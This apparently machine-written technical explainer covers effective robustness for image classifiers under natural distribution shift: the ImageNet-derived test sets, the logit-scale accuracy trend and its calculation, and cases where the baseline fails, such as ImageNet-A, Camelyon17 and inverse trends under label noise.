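# Effective robustness and whether any intervention beats the in-distribution accuracy trend

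## Shifted test sets and the accuracy trend

Effective robustness measures how much better a machine-learning model performs on data unlike its training data than its ordinary test score predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* for image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "throne". Developers build a classifier by giving a neural network a large collection of labelled pictures, the training set, and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. They then score it on a test set of labelled pictures not used in training. Accuracy is the percentage of test pictures for which the classifier's answer matches the label.

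The training set and the test set usually come from the same pool of images, so a high test score is evidence that a classifier works on new images like the ones it was trained on. In use, it will have to classify images that other people took, in other places and for other reasons. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on a test set that resembles the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set with the same classes but whose images were collected or styled differently.

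Researchers call the difference between the two collections a distribution shift. A shift is synthetic if the testers alter the pictures, such as by adding noise, blur or simulated fog, or by computing tiny pixel changes that make a classifier err (adversarial examples). A natural shift arises between sets of unmodified real images. Synthetic shifts are precise and easy to produce, since testers can apply the same blur to any picture. Natural shifts mix small changes in lighting, composition and the objects themselves, so nobody can write them down as a formula, but they better represent the images a classifier receives in use.

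### The test sets

Most of this research starts from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its 50,000-image validation set serves as the ID test set because most papers developed and compared their models on it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's makers chose the pictures. They collected candidates from image searches, largely on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and showed each one to several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers ticked the pictures that showed a given class. A picture's selection frequency is the fraction of workers who ticked it, and ImageNet's makers kept only pictures with a high selection frequency.

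ImageNetV2 is an attempt to recreate the ImageNet validation set with new images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected Flickr photographs from roughly the same years and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with instructions close to the originals. Each grid also included some of the old validation images, so the team could measure how often workers selected them. For each class, the team then chose ten new pictures, matching their selection frequencies to those of the old images, and removed mislabeled pictures by hand. The final set has 10,000 pictures.

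ObjectNet was designed to remove cues found in ImageNet, which often shows objects in typical surroundings and from few angles. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomised the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. The dataset has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and these contain 18,574 pictures according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). On the shared classes, Barbu and colleagues found a drop of 40–45% for classifiers trained on ImageNet. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Borji, in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), objected that many of the pictures are cluttered scenes, so a score on the whole picture mixes recognising an object with finding it. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) puts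 the gain from isolating the object first at around 30% at most, which still leaves a gap of at least 15% to ImageNet.

Two further sets change the medium. ImageNet-R holds renditions (paintings, sculptures and other depictions) of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch holds black-and-white sketches. The workers who selected ImageNet's images were told to avoid drawings and paintings, so a model trained only on ImageNet was trained on few pictures of this kind.

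ImageNet-A is a deliberately hard test set. It contains only labelled pictures from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites that a ResNet-50, a standard neural network, got wrong. This filter ties the set's difficulty to one network, which causes a sharp bend in the accuracy trend.

The video-frame sets are ImageNet-Vid-Robust, with 1,109 images in 30 broad classes, and YTBB-Robust, with 2,530 images in 24. Each item is an "anchor" frame and its neighbours in the video, which look similar to a person. Accuracy on the anchor frames can be compared with accuracy on ImageNet photographs, as with ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which a classifier must classify every frame in the neighbourhood correctly. When a shifted set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they computed ID accuracy on the matching classes so that the two accuracies would be comparable.

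Two training sets also recur. YFCC-15M contains about 15 million Flickr photographs with their accompanying text. LAION-400M contains about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

### The trend

Every model that Recht and colleagues tested did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original validation set, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The losses follow a pattern, though. Across models from 21% to 83% accurate, a straight line gives a good estimate of the new score from the old one:

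OOD accuracy ≈ 1.11 × ID accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152 has 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The trend line predicts 66.7% on the shifted test set, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. The ranking of the models also hardly changed, with ResNet-152 21st and AlexNet 64th on both sets.

The slope of 1.11 is evidence against an obvious explanation for the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2, that years of tuning models on the same validation images had led to overfitting. If it had, the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have gained least on new images. Instead, each percentage point gained on ImageNet came with slightly more than a point on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount, which their experiment could not detect.

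Taori and colleagues found the same trend in a larger study. They fitted a line to the accuracies of 78 standard models, all trained on ImageNet without any robustness intervention, with both axes on the logit scale, where the trend is close to straight. The line accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% on both ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames, and 83% on the YTBB-Robust anchors. The YTBB-Robust fit is probably weaker because the set is small and its classes match ImageNet's poorly. So the trend extends beyond ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to avoid a shift and produced only a mild one.

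Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a toy model. Give every picture a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on that set works out as

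accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

When accuracies are plotted on an axis scaled by the inverse of Φ, each is a linear function of s. The same s governs both test sets, so OOD accuracy on this scale is a linear function of ID accuracy, and the difficulties of the two sets determine its slope and offset. Recht and colleagues do not propose this model as the true explanation, but it helps show what leaving the line would require. In the model, two classifiers with equal ID accuracy have equal skill, so they must also have equal accuracy on the shifted set. If one does better there, the two must differ in which images are hard for them, and a single skill number no longer describes them.

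The size of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 is less well supported than the linear trend, because it depends on how the images are selected. Recht and colleagues drew two easier test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. The average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2 when they used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points when they used the most frequently selected images in each class.

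Engstrom and colleagues then showed that noise in the workers' votes had slightly skewed the matching of selection frequencies. Each candidate's score came from about ten workers, so some pictures scored high by chance. This happened more often with the Flickr candidates, which were on average less clear-cut than ImageNet's pictures. When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh votes per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They estimate that after correction, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remain unexplained.

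This substantially corrects any claim about how much accuracy classifiers lose on a faithful copy of ImageNet, but it affects the trend much less. The corrected accuracies still fall on a line, with a slope of 1.01 instead of the 1.13 they estimated before the correction, and effective robustness depends on that line.

### Human labelers on the same pictures

A drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 would not reflect a weakness in the classifiers if the images were mislabelled or unrecognisable. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) by having people classify the images. The much-cited human error rate of 5.1%, from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), could not show how people perform under a shift because it came from one annotator labelling 1,500 ordinary test images.

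The five labelers all co-wrote the paper. They trained on ImageNet validation pictures not used in the test, did not practice on ImageNetV2, and wrote themselves a guide to the finer class distinctions, such as those among the 118 dog breeds. Each then labeled 1,000 pictures from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. The team scored people and models by multi-label accuracy, which accepts any correct label. Ordinary scoring accepts only one label, but about a fifth of ImageNet pictures have more than one correct label. For example, a photograph labeled "desk" may also show a monitor and a coffee mug.

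| Model or person | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 |

No person lost as much as one point of accuracy, and one did slightly better on ImageNetV2. All the models in the study lost between 5 and 8 points, including FixRes, which had also trained on a billion Instagram images. Human A was less accurate than FixRes on ImageNet but more accurate on ImageNetV2, so the smaller drop can't be explained by a higher starting score.

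These results call for caution because the labelers were five authors who trained for months, not a sample of the public. Labelers A, B and C had also reviewed all the test images earlier to decide which labels were valid, and took a six-month break to reduce the effect of memory. But D and E had never seen the images, and their scores held up just as well. Each set had 1,000 images, so each score is uncertain by one to two points. Human accuracy could therefore have dropped slightly, but it is unlikely that all five people had a drop as large as the models'.

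The experiment also bears on the correction by Engstrom and colleagues. Mechanical Turk workers were slightly less likely to select ImageNetV2 pictures as matching their labels, and that difference explains much of why classifiers fail on them. Yet trained people label these pictures as well as the originals. The pictures are less typical but still show enough to identify the object, so the remaining gap looks like a fault of the models. The evidence covers only ImageNetV2 and doesn't show that people's accuracy would hold up on ObjectNet or ImageNet-Sketch.

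Models have since caught up with people in ID accuracy. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found that two newer models beat the 97.4% that the best of the five human labelers scored with updated labels, though people kept a slight lead on inanimate objects. The comparison used the ImageNet validation images, so it does not show that models lose less accuracy under shift.

### Why a higher shifted score is not enough

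The trend makes it hard to say which of two models is more robust. Taori and colleagues give an example with made-up numbers, in which one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model ranks first by OOD accuracy, by one point. But its accuracy drops 14 points between the two test sets, compared with 5 for the first model, and most people would call the first model more robust.

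ID accuracy is a confounder because it raises the score on the shifted set whether or not a model is especially resistant to the shift. Papers had commonly cited higher accuracy on some shifted test set as evidence that a new method improved robustness. Taori and colleagues found that in many cases the model had just become better at ImageNet, and that the trend already accounted for the rise.

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the OOD accuracy that ordinary models with the same ID accuracy reach. This is a fairer comparison than the size of the drop. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the best model lost 10.7, but the slope of the trend line is above 1, so a more accurate model should be expected to lose somewhat less.

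By this standard, a decade of better architectures did little for robustness, because it moved models up the line but not above it. A robustness intervention is any change to training, data, architecture or weights that aims to raise OOD accuracy, and it succeeds by this standard only if it lifts a model above the line. The human labelers are above the line, and so, more recently, are contrastive image-text models such as CLIP, which learn by matching images with their captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that these models lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet models lose 12. It remains an open question which interventions, if any, move a model off the trend, and which parts of them are responsible.

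## How effective robustness is calculated

Effective robustness measures how far a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is from the accuracy trend. To calculate it, researchers choose a set of ordinary models, restrict both test sets to their shared classes, and convert the models' accuracies to the logit scale. They then fit a line that predicts OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, convert its prediction for the new model back into a percentage, and subtract that from the model's measured OOD accuracy.

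### From two accuracies to one number

A model has zero effective robustness if it falls on the line fitted to ordinary models, called baseline models. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 standard models, leaving out 86 models with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on substantially more data. Including those models would have shifted the line toward them and understated some of their gains.

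Baseline models also need to span the range from low to high accuracy, as Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) covered this range by training the same few architectures on subsets of the data of different sizes. This works because training on a random subset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line, as Fang and colleagues stress.

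Without the restriction to shared classes, the two scores would come from tasks of different difficulty, because choosing among the 113 labels that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet is easier than choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Taori and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set to check that the restriction had not skewed their results.

The next step puts both accuracies on the logit scale. For an accuracy x, written as a fraction,

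logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

For an accuracy x, the odds of a right answer are x / (1 − x), or the number of right answers for each wrong one. Taking the natural log of the odds turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 76% into 1.15, 90% into 2.20 and 99% into 4.60. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 67%. Both steps roughly double the odds.

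The accuracy scale is stretched because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a sloping straight line in plain percentages can only hold over part of the range. For example, Recht and colleagues' straight line for ImageNetV2 predicts a negative accuracy for any model below about 18%. Taori and colleagues chose the logit scale because it gave the best straight-line fits in their data, and because a gain of one percentage point represents more progress when few errors remain.

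Some papers use the probit scale, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve Φ, instead of the logit scale. The choice makes little difference. On ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues found that a straight line accounts for 98.4% of the variation when accuracies are plotted as plain percentages, 99.5% on the probit scale and 99.6% on the logit scale.

The fit itself is an ordinary linear regression. It finds the slope w and the intercept b that make the squared vertical distances between the line and the baseline models as small as possible. To turn a point on the line back into an accuracy, researchers apply the inverse of the logit, expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In the notation of Shi and colleagues, the predicted OOD accuracy for a model with ID accuracy x is

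β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

and the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_id(f))

where acc_id and acc_ood are its accuracies on the ID and OOD test sets. A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model above it has a positive ρ. The subtraction uses percentage points, although the fit uses logits. This makes ρ easy to read but causes difficulties near 100%.

### A worked example

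Take an invented line with w = 1 and b = −0.6, and an invented model with 76% ID accuracy.

1. The odds are 0.76 / 0.24 = 3.17, so logit(0.76) = 1.153.
2. The line gives 1 × 1.153 − 0.6 = 0.553.
3. Converting back, expit(0.553) = 0.635, so an ordinary model with this ID accuracy should have 63.5% OOD accuracy.
4. If the model has 66% OOD accuracy, then ρ = 66 − 63.5 = +2.5 points.

With a slope of 1, the line multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The invented numbers are close to real ones. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues report w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896, which predict 64.0% OOD accuracy for a model with 76% ID accuracy.

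Whether a gain of 2.5 points is large depends partly on the size of the test set, because a different sample of pictures would have given a slightly different score. Taori and colleagues drew a 99.5% Clopper–Pearson interval around each accuracy. This is the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the number of right answers the model gave. At 66% accuracy, the interval extends about 1.3 points either way for the 10,000 pictures of ImageNetV2 and about 4 points for the 1,109 anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. A gain of 2.5 points would exceed this margin on ImageNetV2 but could easily be chance on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

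The line is also uncertain, because a different set of baseline models would have produced a slightly different one. Taori and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate this uncertainty. They drew models at random from their baseline set, so that the same model could come up several times or not at all, and refitted the line. They repeated this 1,000 times and shaded the band that covers 95% of the lines.

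A narrow band means that the position of the line is well known, but ordinary models can still fall outside the band. Taori and colleagues' list of results includes four ResNet-50 networks from separate, ordinary training runs, with ImageNet accuracies between 75.7% and 76.1%. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31 points, a spread of 1.1 points. Other standard models in the list range from about −0.9 to +1.0. An effective robustness of half a point on ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that an intervention had any effect.

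### How random guessing raises the score

Effective robustness can go up when a model gets worse. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple way to make this happen with any model that is better than chance. For each picture, a random draw determines whether to keep the model's answer or replace it with a random label.

Apply this to an ordinary model on the invented line, with 76% ID and 63.5% OOD accuracy, and replace half of its answers with guesses among 1,000 classes. A guess is right once in a thousand times, so the new accuracies are

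ID: 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 38.1%

OOD: 0.5 × 63.5% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 31.8%

For an ID accuracy of 38.1%, the line predicts 25.2% OOD accuracy, so the spoiled model has ρ = +6.6 points, more than twice the +2.5 of the model that really improved. Replacing even one answer in ten gives ρ = +2.8 points.

The cause is the shape of the trend, which is straight on the logit scale but curves below the diagonal in plain percentages. Mixing in guesses shrinks both accuracies in nearly the same proportion, so in plain percentages the mixed models lie on a straight line from the original model to the point where both accuracies equal chance. This line passes above the curved trend.

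The effect also appears with the values that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to real models, not just with the invented line. With those values, replacing half the answers of a model with 76% accuracy gives about 3.9 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The main outliers that Taori and colleagues found among accurate models on that test set had between 1.1 and 2.1 points.

To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues defined a second measure, relative robustness. If f is a model without the intervention and f′ is the same model with it, then

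τ(f′) = acc_ood(f′) − acc_ood(f)

Relative robustness is the change in OOD accuracy. For the half-guessing model, it is 31.8 − 63.5 = −31.7 points, so the damage is clear. But relative robustness is not sufficient either, because it does not correct for ID accuracy. An ordinary model that moves along the invented trend line from 76% to 80% ID accuracy gains 5.2 points of OOD accuracy.

| Invented model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | ρ (points) | τ (points) |
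|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.0 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 0 | – |
| More accurate ordinary model | 80.0 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 0 | +5.2 |
| Model with a useful intervention | 76.0 | 66.0 | 63.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Half the answers random | 38.1 | 31.8 | 25.2 | +6.6 | −31.7 |

Taori and colleagues say a useful intervention should have both a positive ρ and a positive τ. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) also uses both measures, on the grounds that effective robustness alone is not enough, especially for models trained on few labelled examples.

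Miller and colleagues call deliberate guessing "a peculiar intervention" because it lowers both accuracies, but interventions used in practice can have a similar result. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues evaluated adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with the stricter, every-frame test on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The networks' effective robustness averaged +4.3 points and their relative robustness −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy between the anchor frame and its neighbours than the trend predicts, but a ResNet-50 without adversarial training classified more of the difficult frames correctly.

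The same study's ImageNetV2 results include a starker case. A ResNet-50 trained on out-of-focus pictures has an ImageNet accuracy of 31.9%, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but its effective robustness (ρ) is +1.3 points. Ranking models by ρ alone would place it above EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), one of the study's main positive outliers, which has an ImageNet accuracy of 88.3% and an effective robustness of +1.1 points.

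Rankings of this kind fail because ρ does not mean the same thing at every accuracy. The ordinary model in the example has ρ = 0 at 76% ID accuracy. When guesses lower its accuracy to 68%, ρ rises to +2.8, and at 38% it reaches +6.6, although the model has learned nothing new. A low-accuracy model with ρ = +5 points may therefore be no better than a more accurate ordinary model whose predictions have been mixed with guesses.

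Comparing models at similar ID accuracy removes most of this problem. If two models have the same ID accuracy, the fitted line's prediction β is the same for both and cancels out, so the difference in their effective robustness is the difference in their OOD accuracies. The choice of comparison model still matters. The half-guessing model scores 6.6 points higher OOD than an ordinary model with 38% ID accuracy, and only a comparison with the model it came from shows the loss in accuracy.

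Calculating τ requires a matched pair of models, one with the intervention and one without. A model built from scratch with new data and a new training method, such as CLIP, has no single baseline without the intervention, so its τ depends on which model researchers choose for comparison. They have to rely more on ρ, the two raw accuracies, and experiments that change one ingredient at a time.

### What the number depends on

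Every value of ρ is relative to a baseline, and papers choose different ones. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models trained from scratch on the reference data. The set of models varies between experiments, and the researchers confirm each time that its accuracies form a line. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) uses the trend among language models that had all their parameters adjusted on the task. This baseline is reasonable for that field, but those models, which had already learned from other text, then have an effective robustness of about zero by construction.

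Effective robustness can depend heavily on which models serve as the baseline. Miller and colleagues found that on iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on the animal photographs. The ImageNet-trained networks have nonzero effective robustness if the other group is the baseline, but about zero if they serve as their own baseline.

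The formula also varies. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) computes one value from accuracy averaged over several shifted sets, so a large gain on sketches can hide the lack of a gain on photographs. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) fits a straight line to untransformed accuracies. It also compares two parts of the ordinary validation set, one whose images contain the most of the misleading cues that tend to accompany a class and one whose images contain the fewest. Its values are therefore not comparable with those of Taori and colleagues. All versions assume that the baseline models fall along a usable line, which they do not for some shifts. Shi and colleagues found that the result can also change with the choice of ID test set.

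Extrapolation adds further uncertainty. Andreassen and colleagues fit the ImageNetV2 trend to accuracies published by Recht and colleagues, which run from 21% to 83%. Within that range, the exact shape of the trend matters little. At 76% ID accuracy, for example, the logit fit and a straight line in plain percentages both predict about 64% OOD accuracy. At 95%, the logit fit predicts 90% and the straight line 85%. A model with 95% ID accuracy and 88% OOD accuracy would be about 2 points below the logit fit and nearly 3 above the straight line, so the sign of its effective robustness would depend on which curve was used.

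The logit and probit fits are better supported than a straight line through the plain accuracies, but the data do not prove that either is the true shape. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fits two straight pieces to the plain accuracies, joined near the low end, and they account for 99.7% of the variation, almost exactly as much as the probit line. Several curves can therefore fit the same models but give different predictions outside those models' accuracy range. The most accurate new models are the most likely to fall outside the range of an old baseline, so their effective robustness is reliable only if the baseline also includes ordinary models of about the same accuracy.

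Even with a perfect trend line, the same gain on the logit scale is worth fewer percentage points as accuracy approaches 100%. The 2.5-point gain in the worked example, from 63.5% to 66%, is a rise of 0.11 on the logit scale. The same rise is worth about 1.0 point for a model with a predicted OOD accuracy of 90%, and 0.2 points at 98%, where no model could gain more than 2 points. A fall in ρ from one generation of models to the next may therefore mean only that the newer models had less room above the line. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracies and showing the models in a scatter plot, which also lets readers measure the distance from the trend on the logit scale.

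## Where the accuracy baseline fails

Effective robustness is measured OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy predicted by the baseline, so any error in the baseline changes the score, and a model can score high or low for reasons unrelated to robustness. The trend used as the baseline can be curved, noisy or negative. It can also be straight on a test set that does not expose the weakness being studied.

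### What a straight trend requires

Miller and colleagues worked out a simple case in which a nearly straight trend must appear. Each picture is a list of d numbers. Pictures of one class scatter around an average μ and pictures of the other around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by a list of weights θ, adds them up and answers by the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

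ID accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The shift multiplies μ by a, moves it a distance b in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by c. The same calculation then gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (a/c) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (b/(cσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line on the probit scale, with slope a/c. The second term moves a classifier off the line by an amount that depends on how closely its weights align with the shift. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this term is small. For d = 10,000, θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 0.01.

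The argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. This assumption fails if someone chooses the shift to hurt particular models, or if a model has learned from extra data that resemble the shifted pictures. The linear trend also fails if the spread of the data changes in shape and not just in size. Real photographs are far more complicated than this simple setup, but these conditions help make sense of real failures.

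### The bend on ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains only images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, so it comes close to a shift chosen to hurt a particular model. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it (0.5% for 200 classes). Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. They therefore fitted the baseline in two pieces, one below ResNet-50's accuracy and one above it.

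A single line through this bend would be too high near ResNet-50 and too low at both ends, so the most accurate ordinary models would appear to have effective robustness. The two-piece fit removes that error, but its flat piece predicts about 0.5% for every model, so the residual there is little more than raw OOD accuracy. The steep piece magnifies errors in ID accuracy. The 200 matching classes have about 10,000 validation images, so an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 1.1 points either way at the 99.5% level. With a slope of 8, an error of 1.1 points moves the prediction by about 9 points, although models tested on the same images share part of the error.

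The steep segment also shows that the filtered pictures were not hard for classifiers in general. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language, a filtered test called Swag. When Swag came out, the best model had 59% accuracy, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new model, BERT, reached 86%.

Baselines can also fail at low accuracy on unfiltered test sets. Miller and colleagues added old methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours to the ImageNet plots. These methods fall fairly near the line on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames. The line predicts their accuracy poorly on ObjectNet and the YTBB-Robust anchor frames, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason open.

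### Weak trends

R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. A model's typical distance from the line is √(1 − R²) times the spread in OOD accuracy across models, with both measured on the scale of the fit. That distance is 6% of the spread when R² is 0.996 and 77% when R² is 0.40. Miller and colleagues found R² values across this whole range.

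| Training data | What changes in the shifted test set | R² (probit scale) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | New pictures, similar collection (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New pictures, similar collection (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst-scoring region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
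| CIFAR-10 | Added Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | New hospital | 0.40 |
| Camelyon17, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New hospital | 0.05 |

In Camelyon17, models predict whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. They train on patches from three hospitals and are tested on patches from a fourth, where staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranges from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Any baseline that depends only on ID accuracy predicts the same OOD accuracy for all of these models, so their effective robustness differs by up to 45 points, even without a robustness intervention.

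Random variation between training runs does not seem to be the main cause. When Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the results, R² was still 0.39. It rose to 0.77 when they varied the colours of the training patches to imitate differences between hospitals, and to 0.95 when they also averaged over runs. But all these models had fairly high ID accuracy, so the tight trend may not extend to less accurate ones.

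The test set may also contribute to the poor fit. Its 85,054 patches come from only 10 slides, and patches from one slide look alike. Miller and colleagues imitated this with an aeroplane-versus-cat test set built from altered copies of original pictures. With one or two originals per class the fit was very poor, and with hundreds it was much better (R² of 0.94 against 0.66). A confidence interval that treats the patches as independent is therefore much too narrow.

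The result for Gaussian noise agrees with the toy case. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, but ordinary noise alters each pixel independently, so it changes the shape of the data's spread. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

A flawed ID test set can also make the baseline fail. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, and an early version of iWildCam split them at random between the training and ID test sets, so near-copies of training pictures ended up in the test set. The pretrained networks all scored high on the ID test while their OOD scores varied widely, which made the trend almost vertical. On such a trend, a tiny difference in ID accuracy greatly changes the predicted OOD accuracy, so the residual means very little. A later version split the pictures by date, and a usable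 trend appeared.

### Inverse trends

A trend slopes downwards when a feature helps on one test set and misleads on the other. Suppose cows stand on grass in the training pictures and on sand in the shifted ones, while camels do the reverse. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on test pictures like the training ones and the worse it does on the shifted ones. The background is a spurious feature, meaning it correlates with the class in the training data but isn't part of what defines the class.

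Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse trend on Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained from different random starts and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). For nearly every network, the versions trained longer had slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. Because the ID differences were small, the team also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy, which made the downward slope clear. They also showed an upward slope at lower ID accuracy, which suggests that OOD accuracy peaks and then falls as the model fits the training hospitals more closely.

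Earlier studies could easily have missed these downward slopes. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the slopes disappeared into one vertical band. They also found inverse trends, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, this time using standard training methods. On one of these, Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the type of bird, the models with the best ID accuracy were clearly different from those with the best OOD accuracy.

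Positive relative robustness can come from early stopping rather than a new method. Suppose a network's OOD accuracy falls during the last epochs of training. Stopping earlier gives lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy, so against an upward-sloping baseline both effective and relative robustness are positive. The gain is real, but a researcher who picked the epoch by OOD accuracy could credit it to the new method being tested. A fair comparison has to choose the stopping point for the ordinary models in the same way.

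### Label noise can reverse the line

Spurious features do not always produce an inverse trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that the trend can depend on how many training labels are wrong. They gave handwritten digits one of two labels, flipped some of the labels at random, and coloured the digits so that colour correlated with the resulting label. They trained small networks until they fitted every training label, then tested them on digits with correct labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were.

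The same test on satellite images used more than 400 networks and an artificial link between region and label. One condition also corrupted labels with probability 0.5. The trend was positive for networks trained on clean labels and inverse for networks that fitted all the noisy labels. It was positive but weaker for networks whose training stopped before they fitted every noisy label. So on these images, the spurious link reversed the trend only when networks also memorised the wrong labels.

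The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear model. The features that really determine the class cannot explain a wrong label, so a model that must fit it has to put weight on irrelevant ones. These weights do little damage on ID pictures but become harmful when the shift moves the irrelevant features. Suppose the model uses k of them, with weights between m and M in size, and the shift pushes against these weights with average strength g and random spread s. If C is the highest score the model gives any picture and is less than kmg, then Sanyal and colleagues prove that the shift overturns a positive answer with a probability of at least

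1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(mg − C/k)² / (2s²M²)

With the invented values m = M = s = 1, g = 0.5 and C = 5, this bound is 46% for k = 20 and 98% for k = 50. More training data can lower OOD accuracy, because at the same error rate the model has more wrong labels to memorise and so uses more irrelevant features. In simulations with 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

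These results are a reason for caution when comparing large, noisy web datasets with small, clean ones. They don't imply that such comparisons will show inverse trends, because the experiments combined strong noise with a planted shortcut, and the reversal also involved complete memorisation.

### Straight trends that hide shortcuts

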